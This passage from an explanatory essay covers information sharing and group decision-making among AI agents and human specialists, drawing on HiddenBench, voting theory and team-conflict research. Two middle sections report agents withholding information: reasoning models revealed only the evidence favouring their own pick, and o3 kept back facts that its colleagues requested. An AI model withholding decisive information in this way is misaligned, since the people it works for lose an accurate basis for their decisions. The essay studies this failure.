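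Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of 200 more that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own share.

The researchers then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When each agent had only some of the facts, agents chose the right option after discussion 30.1% of the time on average. A single agent with all the facts chose it 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% after discussion, against 98% with all the facts. For GPT-5 Nano, discussion made almost no difference. Models that did well on the tasks alone did not reliably do well on them in a group.

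The agents in each group had the same objective and no department to defend, so these failures were purely about information. Giving every specialist the company's goal would not have prevented them.

For three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people online. The participants chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned a small bonus for right answers. The table shows how often individuals chose correctly.

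| Groups of four | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people were worse than GPT-4.1 at using a complete set of facts but better at assembling one. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for the people and less than a third for the agents. Three tasks are too few to say how general this difference is.

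The set-up caused some of the agents' trouble. Nobody told them that they had different information, and they were asked to reply in one or two sentences, which left little room for evidence. On the same three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13% at 20.

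The groups failed mostly because agents didn't share decisive facts. The agents could use those facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues appended everything each agent knew to its first message on a sample of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Larger groups generally did worse, as the probability argument would suggest. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than 1 in groups of seven, though groups of six gained more than groups of five. Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each group size above four, and the tasks differed between sizes, so the exact pattern may not mean much.

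### Structured discussion and Consilience

Li and colleagues also tried a simple change to the discussion on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The agents are not told that their information differs.

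| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

A few extra sentences of instruction produced this very large improvement, but the instructions suit these tasks unusually well. Each agent has only a handful of facts, so two rounds of sharing one or two facts each can bring out most of what the group needs. A finance lead may have thousands of figures and has to guess which ones would change somebody else's mind.

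*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller to run the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. From these reports and the transcript, the controller estimates how uncertain the group is, how far its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident on little evidence. It then has one agent challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact, or speak up after a long silence. For a challenge or an explanation, it chooses the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. Otherwise, it chooses the agent that has spoken least.

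Before each turn, the system tries the available moves on copies of the discussion. If the controller's choice does worse than the best alternative by more than a set threshold, the system uses the alternative. Babu and colleagues calibrate the threshold on earlier discussions, which gives a statistical guarantee about the quality of each move, as measured by a score based on factors such as uncertainty, repetition and length. The guarantee does not cover whether the final answer is right.

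Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller was also the simplest, a set of fixed rules. It averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents just took turns. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the controller matched or beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them. Receiving the evidence in stages may help a model combine it. But the comparison is not quite even, because trying out several moves before each turn takes far more computation than reading the facts once. The controller also could not make up for a model that was too weak to use the evidence. With the fixed rules, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B reached only 29%.

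Babu and colleagues removed the moves one at a time, and accuracy fell most when they removed the one that draws facts from quiet agents. A human chair can do much the same by asking the person who has said least to share anything they know that nobody has mentioned.

### Do newer models share more?

Models have become much more capable since Li and colleagues ran their tests, but newer results are not much better when agents talk without such help. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The groups voted correctly 24.6% of the time, although the same model scored 89.7% when given every fact. A search of the messages for exact wording found private facts stated in full in only 1.7% of cases, though it will have missed paraphrases. Still, when Imel and colleagues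 gave the full transcript to a fresh copy of the model, it did worse (26%) than a copy with no notes (36%).

They also found a version of the common-knowledge effect. In a second set of tasks, they gave the model a complete list of facts, each marked with the agents that had stated it. When the misleading facts were the widely held ones, deleting these marks raised accuracy from 73% to 97%. The model seems to have treated repetition as evidence, even though all the agents had received the repeated facts from the same source.

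An orchestrator should not simply favour rare facts, because they can be misleading. Imel and colleagues tested a rule that condensed a discussion by keeping the facts the fewest agents had mentioned. With two small models, the rule led to the right decision more than 90% of the time when the private facts were the helpful ones, but between 18% and 40% when they were the misleading ones. Averaged over all the arrangements, it did no better than keeping facts at random.

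Models that reason at length before answering can be selective about what they share. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as members of a hiring panel. In each round, an agent could reveal one of its private findings about the candidates. The reasoning models mostly revealed findings that supported their own choice and withheld those that favoured the better candidate. The much older GPT-4o mini revealed the decisive evidence more often but used it less well. Although nobody had paid the reasoning models or told them to take a side, they behaved rather like the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

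Some agents fail to share even when another agent asks for a specific item. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simulated company and told them to maximise its total revenue. Each agent needed information that others held, and a public directory listed who had what. Agents lost nothing by sending information. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed. Groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%.

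To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange separately. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could request the right information and use it. When the system made all the requests and left the agents to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information it had no reason to keep. A small bonus for sharing helped models with this problem. However, o3-mini did far worse with automatic requests (17%) than without them, so the sheer number of requests may have been part of the problem.

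All of these were 2025 models, but the experiment qualifies the claim that HiddenBench failures are purely informational. Li and colleagues gave their agents a common objective, which agents do not necessarily act on. A designer who finds that a fact never reached the orchestrator should check whether the agent failed to see that it mattered, or knew it did and still did not send it.

Agents can also fail after sharing plenty of information. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among groups of 2 to 100 agents. The agents knew that the others had the rest, and they exchanged it readily. But the best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 37% on average. It scored 62% on problems where the agents could combine their separate results, such as finding the largest number, and 12% on those where every agent needed data from every other, such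 as sorting a long list. When the task makes it obvious that information is missing, the difficulty seems to shift from disclosing facts to putting them together.

A group can reach the right answer without pooling its knowledge. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split medical case histories among agents and scored both the final answer and the group's record of the facts. Even when every fact was reliable, dividing the facts among agents made the record about 34% less accurate than giving them all to one agent. The answers became only 7% to 12% less accurate, because most questions depended on just part of the record. A company team might likewise divide this quarter's chips sensibly but lose a fault report that it will need next quarter.

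### When departments speak different languages

A specialist may know exactly what to pass on and still find it hard to explain. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) argues that because people can learn only so many technical terms, an efficient vocabulary has precise words for common events and vague words for rare ones. But events that are common in one department may be rare in the next, so a vocabulary that suits one may not suit the other.

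Suppose that chips fail from overheating, memory errors or network faults, and that each department can use only two words for these failures. In the machine room, 80% of failures are overheating and 10% are of each other kind. The engineers there do best with one word for overheating and another for everything else. Anyone who hears the vague word needs an hour to identify the fault, so the average is 0.2 hours per report. In the research department, 80% of failures are network faults, so the best vocabulary has one word for network faults and another for everything else. The average there is also 0.2 hours.

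If the researchers adopt the engineers' words, they will hear the vague one 90% of the time and lose an average of 0.9 hours per report. A common vocabulary makes it easier for the departments to talk to each other, but if both produce equal numbers of reports, it raises the average time lost within departments from 0.2 to 0.55 hours per report. Separate vocabularies are better if the departments rarely need each other, but a common one may be worth the lost time if they need each other constantly.

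The company can also keep both vocabularies and employ a translator who knows them. The people who linked departments in Lawrence and Lorsch's plastics firms probably did some of this translation. But a translator costs a salary and can become a bottleneck or leave something out.

AI agents that run on the same model start with the same very large vocabulary, so this barrier should be lower for them. The barrier can return when designers compress messages to save money. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent sent a table of 1,024 entries in a compact code. The whole table arrived, but the receiving agent answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right once Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning.

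## Would specialists still disagree if they all knew the same things?

Suppose the company's leads share everything, so that each has read the fault logs, the market studies and the accounts. They might still disagree about the odds, or about how much each outcome matters. Perfectly rational people with the same evidence can disagree about the odds only if their beliefs differed before they saw any of it. If the leads also weigh the outcomes differently, the company needs some way to combine their views, and every method has drawbacks.

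### Aumann's agreement theorem

A *prior* is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different estimates of an event's probability, even if they have seen different evidence. Both must follow the rules of probability, and their estimates must be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Estimates become common knowledge if the two people tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

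In an example adapted from Aumann's paper, a fault has four equally likely causes, and the training run will be late if the cause is number 1 or number 4. The research lead can tell whether the cause is one of the first two or one of the last two. The infrastructure lead can tell only whether it is number 4. The actual cause is number 1, so the research lead knows it is number 1 or 2 and puts the chance of a delay at one half. The infrastructure lead has ruled out only number 4 and puts the chance at one third.

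Each could work out the other's estimate in advance, and their estimates would still differ. The difference disappears when they take turns stating their estimates aloud. The infrastructure lead says "one third", so the research lead learns that the cause is not number four. If it were number three, the research lead would now know this and lower their estimate to zero. Instead, the research lead says "still one half". From this, the infrastructure lead can rule out number three and also changes their estimate to one half.

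The theorem has a short proof. If it is common knowledge that the research lead's estimate is q, then the lead's private evidence would produce q in every situation that the leads' common knowledge leaves open. Averaging over those situations gives q as the probability of a delay given common knowledge alone. By the same argument, the infrastructure lead's estimate also equals the probability given common knowledge alone. Because the leads share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so their estimates must be equal.

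People can agree in this sense without using everything they know. In Chu and Shen's connector example, both agents agree on 50% at once, although their combined facts would make them certain. An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people who start with no idea how biased a coin is. Someone who has seen one head puts the chance of another at two thirds, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If the two people keep exchanging revised estimates, they will eventually agree, but telling each other how many tosses they saw would be quicker.

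Given the theorem, it seems rather odd that the research lead gives the training run a 60% chance of success while the product lead gives it 30%, since they have read the same documents and heard each other's numbers. One explanation is that they still have different information, because a document can't convey everything someone learns from a career of watching runs recover. Another is that each thinks the other is reasoning badly. Aumann mentions this possibility, noting that people may respect a colleague's judgement and still suspect a systematic bias.

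The remaining explanation is that the specialists have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann's proof relies on this assumption, but he noted that the result might be evidence against it, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily".

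AI agents running on the same model probably come closer to a common prior than human specialists do, since the same training shaped them all. This may help them settle on one estimate, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

### Colleagues who start from different beliefs

The economist Eric Van den Steen studies what he calls *open disagreement*, in which people with no private information hold different priors and accept that they differ. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) models a manager and an employee who both gain if a project succeeds but disagree about which course of action will work. The manager can try to persuade the employee by paying for new evidence, give an order that carries a penalty for disobedience, or do both.

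Suppose the chief executive is 80% sure that the training run is the right plan, while the product lead is 70% sure that the launch is. A pilot study would point to the right plan 70% of the time. The chief executive therefore sees a 62% chance that the pilot will favour the training run, while the product lead sees a 58% chance that it will favour the launch. Both may welcome the pilot because each expects it to convince the other.

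If the pilot favours the training run, the product lead's belief in that plan rises from 30% to 50%. If it favours the launch, the chief executive's belief in the training run falls from 80% to 63%, still high enough to go ahead. Neither result will change the chief executive's decision, but the pilot may still be worth paying for because of its effect on the product lead. In Van den Steen's model, employees put in effort in proportion to their belief in the plan, so a product lead at 50% works two thirds harder on it than one at 30%. Managers therefore rely more on persuasion when a project depends heavily on effort. This result assumes that effort is worth more on a good project than on a bad one. Van den Steen expects the opposite where the effort goes into correcting a bad decision.

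Orders work if disobeying costs the employee more than the employee expects to gain from it. Say that the right choice raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and that success is worth $100,000 to the product lead. With 70% confidence in the launch, the lead expects to gain

0.4 × $100,000 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $16,000

by ignoring an order to support the training run. A $10,000 penalty is too small to secure obedience by itself, but it is enough after a pilot that favours the run. A $20,000 penalty is enough without any pilot. If the chief executive runs one anyway and it favours the launch, the product lead's expected gain from disobedience rises to about $27,600, and the penalty no longer works. Trying to persuade people can thus strengthen a weak manager's authority and weaken a strong one's.

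Raising the product lead's bonus would make things worse, because doubling the reward for success also doubles the $16,000. A share of the proceeds may win over someone who opposes a plan for selfish reasons, but it will make someone who honestly expects the plan to fail fight harder for the alternative. Van den Steen (2007), in *The Limits of Authority*, finds that firms have to rely more on authority and less on incentives to coordinate people who differ in their beliefs than to coordinate people who are after private benefits.

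The same paper gives a reason to delegate. People think their own decisions are better than their manager's, so they work harder on plans they have chosen, although delegation makes coordination worse. A launch depends mostly on the product team's effort, so a company might let the product lead choose its features but have the chief executive decide how to divide the chips. Hiring people who think alike eases this trade-off, but it may also remove one of their reasons for gathering evidence, which in Che and Kartik's model was the hope of changing a colleague's mind.

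### A vote that goes in a circle

If the leads still differ after all this, they could vote. If we use the first section's figures with λ at 0.6, and leave out the infrastructure lead and the reduced run, Plan A (the training run) beats each of B (the launch) and C (the reserve) by two votes to one.

Changing two preferences is enough to undo this result. Suppose the research lead now prefers the reserve to the launch, because research might get the idle chips next quarter, and the finance lead now prefers the launch to the training run, because a launch brings in cash sooner.

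| Lead | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | C | B |
| Product | B | A | C |
| Finance | C | B | A |

Now A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan the company picks, two of the three leads prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

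A single decision-maker can also end up with circular preferences. The mathematician Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that this may happen to people who prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. If ranking the three plans by model quality, revenue and financial safety gives the same three orders as the leads' rankings, a chief executive who compares the plans this way will have the same circular preferences.

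### Arrow's theorem

Other methods besides majority voting have this kind of problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions, which seem modest. The method must work whatever rankings people submit, and the group ranking must have no cycles, though it may have ties. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the individuals rank those two. There must be no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

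This applies to a chief executive or an orchestrator that works only from the specialists' rankings, as well as to a committee. It doesn't mean that most votes produce cyclical results, and it doesn't affect choices between two options, where majority voting works well. A group can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions or by using more information than rankings contain.

For example, the company may not need a method that works for every possible set of rankings. Suppose the leads are choosing how many chips to put into training. Research most wants 1,000, infrastructure 700 and product 300, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Then 700 wins a majority vote against either of the others. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and preferences of this shape, called *single-peaked*, majority voting never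 produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. So turning a choice between rival plans into a choice of amount can help. This fails if half a training run is useless, since the finance lead may then prefer both a full run and no run to half of one.

Another option is to let the ranking of two plans depend on where people place the others. The Borda count gives each plan three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In the cycle above, all three plans tie at six points. The Borda count also rewards people for ranking their favourite's main rival last. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he intended the method for honest people. Good faith may not be enough here, because a lead who is convinced that a plan is best for the company may think that exaggerating a little helps the company.

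The leads could also grade the plans. If the research lead grades plan A excellent, the product lead grades it good and the finance lead grades it poor, its middle grade is good. With the same rankings as before, B and C could each have a middle grade of acceptable, and A would then win. Choosing by the middle grade satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not included this possibility. But the leads must mean roughly the same thing by "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related impossibility result holds if their standards can be very different.

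Finally, the company can use the strength of each preference. Suppose the leads score the plans as follows, in keeping with their circular rankings.

| Lead | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Finance | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 14 |

Plan A wins, but only if a point means the same to everyone. If the finance lead had used a scale from 0 to 20, the totals would be 17 for A, 22 for B and 24 for C, and C would win, although nobody's preferences had changed. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person feels does not get around Arrow's theorem unless one person's strength of feeling can also be compared with another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) sets out this result in detail.

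Baccelli argues that methods that take the other options into account also make comparisons between people, though less openly. The Borda count, for instance, treats one step up any person's list as worth one point. Comparisons are easier for a company than for a society because a company can express many results in dollars.

### Harsanyi's theorem on adding up values

In 1955, Harsanyi gave a reason for adding up scores like these. He measured strength of preference by people's attitudes to gambles. For example, the research lead's score of 4 for plan C means the lead would be as happy with C as with a gamble that gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B.

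Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, where utility is a score of this kind, and that the group does so too. He also assumed that whenever everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

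This is roughly because the group's score for an option can depend only on the members' scores for it. Each member scores a coin toss between two options halfway between their scores for the two, and the group's score must follow the same rule. Weighted sums have this property. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the company still has to choose how much a point from finance counts relative to a point from research.

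In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) stress that Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree on the odds of each gamble. This is a strong requirement. They point out that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to achieve them.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

When people disagree about both the odds and the values, even a unanimous vote can be misleading. Suppose the company is considering a launch, and the results depend on whether demand surges. The product lead values the launch at +10 with a surge and −10 without one, because an unnoticed product is a failure. The infrastructure lead values it at −10 with a surge, which would overload the machines, and +10 without one, because steady traffic would use idle chips. Preparation subtracts 1 from the launch's value to each of them, whether or not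 demand surges, and not launching is worth 0 to both.

The product lead puts the chance of a surge at 0.8 and the infrastructure lead puts it at 0.2. Their expected values are

Product: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) − 1 = 5

Infrastructure: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 5

so both vote yes. But if the company averages their forecasts, the chance of a surge is 0.5. If it also averages their values, the launch is worth 0 with or without a surge, and after the cost it is worth −1.

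In this example, the launch is a bad idea whatever the chance of a surge. One lead will gain 10, the other will lose 10, and each will lose a further 1, so together they are certain to lose 2. The product lead favours a launch only if the chance of a surge is above 55%, and the infrastructure lead only if it is below 45%, so they would never both vote yes if they shared the same forecast.

People can agree on a choice only because their differences in values and beliefs offset each other. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor, traditional country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The rest love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change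 very little. Although nobody is selfish or irrational, Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build.

Suppose the company nevertheless wants to respect every unanimous vote. In the launch example, it would have to favour the same lead on both the forecast and the values. If it adopts the product lead's 80% forecast, launching has an expected value of 5 by the product lead's values and -7 by the infrastructure lead's. The company will then launch only if it gives the product lead's values more than 1.4 times as much weight as the infrastructure lead's.

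Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the difficulty is general. They considered groups that base their forecast only on the members' forecasts and their values only on the members' values. Such a group should adopt any belief that all its members share and never choose an option when every member prefers another. It can guarantee both only by taking its forecast from a single member.

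Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 for a group that follows the same rules of rational choice as its members. If the group must adopt every strict preference that all its members share, one member has to dictate either the group's forecast or its values. Under a somewhat stronger unanimity condition, no method works.

### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the unanimity condition, so that the group must follow its members' shared view of two options only when the members agree on the odds of every outcome involved. The group can then use a weighted average of its members' forecasts and a weighted sum of their values. In the launch example, equal weights give −1, and the company is free not to launch.

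Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the idea with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue that society should not treat this agreement as a justification for the duel, though they do not argue that society should forbid it. Similarly, the two yes votes do not justify the company's launch, but the company might still have good reasons to go ahead.

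A chief executive who sees only the votes cannot detect the problem, and neither can an orchestrator that counts them. It helps to collect forecasts and values separately, or to use the first section's check, in which each lead adopts the other's forecast. In this example, both leads would switch to no because each would then calculate an expected value of −7.

Averaging forecasts can mislead when people have different evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then estimate the chance that the two balls match. Say that 10% of the balls are white, and both people happen to draw one. Each puts the chance of a match at 10%, so the average is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that the balls certainly match, because anyone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%.

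If the two people heard each other's estimates, they would work this out too, much as the leads did with the four causes of the fault. So it makes sense for specialists to exchange evidence and estimates first, and to average their estimates only where they still differ.

The kind of average also matters if more evidence may arrive later. Suppose a market survey produces a result that is four times as likely if demand is going to surge as if it is not. If the company averages the leads' forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 and then updates on the survey, it arrives at 0.8. If each lead updates first, their forecasts become 0.94 and 0.5, which average to only 0.72. The company's forecast should not depend on whether it averages before or after the survey.

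*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can avoid this inconsistency by combining values with an ordinary weighted sum and beliefs with a geometric average. For two equally weighted forecasts, this means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The leads' odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 combine to even odds, and updating on the survey raises these to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the leads update first, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, which also combine to 4 to 1. Dietrich finds that, under mild conditions, only rules of this form keep a group rational both in its choices and in how it learns. However, a specialist who calls an outcome impossible can impose that view on everyone, because any geometric average that includes a zero is zero.

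## Does arguing it out lead to better decisions?

Averaging forecasts or counting votes combines the opinions specialists already hold, while arguing is meant to change some of them. Surveys of thousands of teams support the common advice to managers that personal arguments are bad for a team, but they don't generally support the advice that arguments about the work are good for it. Teams of AI agents tend to compromise even when one of them has the right answer.

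### Task conflict and relationship conflict

Psychologists call disagreement about the work itself *task conflict*, such as when the product lead doubts that the training run will succeed. They call personal friction *relationship conflict*, for example when the product lead can't stand the way the research lead talks in meetings.

Karen Jehn, who studies conflict in organisations, argued in 1995 that task conflict can help a team whose work is not routine. In 1996, Allen Amason similarly distinguished functional from dysfunctional conflict in top management teams. De Dreu and Weingart summarise the reasoning in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003). When a problem has no standard solution, disagreement makes people examine it more closely and may lead them to new ideas. On routine work, it mostly disrupts procedures that already work well.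 Relationship conflict does harm in either case, because people spend their energy on one another instead of the problem. Within a few years, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict is largely useful.

An older view is that conflict of any kind uses up mental capacity. A little conflict may make people think harder, but they think less flexibly as tension rises. In an experiment by Carnevale and Probst (1998), people who expected a hostile negotiation solved problems much less creatively than people who expected a cooperative one.

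### Three meta-analyses

Researchers have tested these views by combining the results of many studies. In most of the studies, team members answered a questionnaire about, for example, how often they disagreed about the work and how much anger there was in the group. Their researchers then compared the answers with the team's performance.

De Dreu and Weingart combined 30 studies. De Wit, Greer and Jehn published a larger analysis in 2012, which is also a chapter of de Wit's 2013 thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict*. For the largest analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun searched for studies up to January 2023. The table shows the average correlation between each kind of conflict and performance, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean more conflict always went with worse performance.

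| Meta-analysis | Studies or samples | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit | 116 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 | −0.09 | −0.28 |

None of the three found that task conflict generally goes with better performance, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.23 means differences in task conflict account for about 5% of the variation in performance, and a correlation of −0.09 means they account for less than 1%.

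The averages differ mainly because the later analyses had more evidence. When de Wit used only the studies that existed at the time of De Dreu and Weingart's analysis, the results were similar to theirs. De Dreu and Weingart had five studies of teams whose main job was to make decisions, and de Wit had 23. Yuan and colleagues followed the same methods as de Wit, so they also attribute the change from −0.01 to −0.09 to newer studies.

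The correlation between task conflict and performance also varies widely around the average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that its true value lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in a bit more than a third of settings.

A dispute over chips is hard to classify in this research. De Dreu and Weingart count arguments about the distribution of resources as task conflict. Later researchers separate out *process conflict*, which concerns who should do what and how the team should organise its work. Yuan and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.33 between process conflict and performance. The four leads are having a task conflict when they argue about whether the training run will succeed. An argument about which of them should control the chips is closer to a process conflict, and perhaps also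 to what Yuan and colleagues call *status conflict*, a struggle over rank, which has a correlation of −0.38 with performance.

### When is task conflict less harmful?

The most consistent finding is that task conflict does less harm when it comes without personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart divided their studies by how closely the two were linked. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 where the link was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. The two later analyses found the same pattern. When de Wit held the other kinds of conflict constant, task conflict had a small positive relationship with performance (0.15), but de Wit advises caution because the underlying studies varied so much.

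Disagreement about the work and personal conflict usually go together, with an average correlation of about 0.54. People may take criticism of their plan as criticism of their competence, or assume that a colleague who objects has a hostile motive. Specialists acting in good faith are particularly at risk of being misread this way. A finance lead who questions the training run for the third time may be doing exactly what the job requires, but the research lead may conclude that the finance lead wants to block research. Simons and Peterson (2000) found that the link between the two kinds of conflict is weaker in teams whose members trust each other.

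Evidence on whether the type of work matters is much less consistent. Jehn's theory implies that task conflict should help most with complex problems. De Dreu and Weingart found the opposite, with correlations of −0.26 for project teams, −0.20 for decision-making teams and 0.04 for production teams, though they had only four studies each of decision-making and production teams. De Wit found no reliable difference between types of task. Yuan and colleagues found that production and service teams suffered most, which is closer to what Jehn expected.

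The evidence on seniority is similarly mixed. De Wit reports a correlation of 0.09 for top management teams, compared with −0.21 for teams lower down. One possible reason is that arguments at the top were less likely to become personal. But Yuan and colleagues had more samples and found no reliable difference.

For a decision such as dividing the chips, the most relevant studies are those that measured decision quality. Across eight samples, Yuan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 between task conflict and decision quality, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67, so the true correlation could easily be negative. The clearest negative result (−0.21) was for ratings of a team's overall effectiveness. Some of this may reflect mood, because task conflict looked more harmful when teams rated their own performance, and a team that has just had a bitter argument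 may judge its work harshly.

The wording of the questionnaires seems to matter too. The usual one asks about "conflicts" and "disagreements", while a newer one asks about debates and discussions. In studies that used the newer questions, task conflict had a more positive relationship with performance and a weaker link to personal friction. The difference in the relationship with performance was no longer clear once Yuan and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Still, "arguing it out" could mean either debating or quarrelling, and people who report frequent conflict may be thinking of quarrels.

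### Did the arguments cause the bad results?

Poor results may cause conflict by leading a team's members to question their strategy (task conflict) and blame each other (relationship conflict). All the studies in De Dreu and Weingart's analysis measured conflict rather than manipulating it, so they can't show whether conflict hurt performance or poor performance caused conflict. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative link between task conflict and performance in studies that measured both at the same time than in studies that measured performance later.

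Experiments are better at showing causes, and several suggest that disagreement improves decisions. De Dreu and Weingart describe one by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002), in which groups made better decisions when their members preferred different options before the discussion. They also cite a review by Schwenk (1990), which found that people make better judgements after hearing a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option.

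These results are compatible with the surveys. The experiments varied what people thought before they met, whereas the surveys asked how much conflict they had afterwards. Two groups can start with the same difference of opinion, and one can learn from it and settle the matter in an hour while the other is still fighting about it a month later. Both begin with the advantage of having more than one view, but the second will report far more conflict.

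Carton and Tewfik (2016), in *A New Look at Conflict Management in Work Groups*, argue that teams should aim for a moderate amount of task conflict and as little as possible of the other kinds. They cite several studies in which teams with moderate task conflict did best. They also warn that reducing one kind of conflict can make another worse. For example, if all four leads share control over the chips, they may feel they have a fairer say but may also start quarrelling over who does what.

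### Consensus with qualification

The management researcher Kathleen Eisenhardt studied how executives argue in industries where delay hurts companies. In a 1989 study of eight microcomputer companies, she compared top management teams that made strategic decisions quickly with teams that made them slowly. The fast teams used more current information about their business and compared more alternatives than the slow teams did.

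The fast teams also followed a rule that Eisenhardt called *consensus with qualification*. The executives discuss an issue and try to agree. If they can't, the executive responsible for that area decides, taking account of what the others have said. The slower teams tended to keep looking for agreement, or to put off the choice until a deadline or an outside event forced it.

Suppose the four leads can't agree on how many chips to keep as spares. Under this rule, the product lead still has a reason to explain how a smaller training run would affect the launch, because the explanation may influence the infrastructure lead's decision. But the product lead can't block the decision by refusing to agree. If the rule required unanimity, the most stubborn lead would have the most power, and each further meeting could leave the four more annoyed with each other.

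Eisenhardt later studied top management teams in 12 technology companies with Jean Kahwajy and Jay Bourgeois, in work published in 1997. De Wit reports that companies whose executives argued a lot about the issues without personal hostility did better than those whose executives had either little conflict or a lot of personal conflict. Jehn's theory predicts this pattern.

The leading plastics firms that Lawrence and Lorsch studied did much the same, confronting disagreements openly and forcing a decision when that failed. But these are all small studies of a few companies, and executives in a successful company may find it easier to argue without hostility. The rule also works best when an issue is clearly one person's responsibility. The number of spares is arguably up to the infrastructure lead, but the division of the whole cluster is up to all four leads.

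### Is a debate better than a vote?

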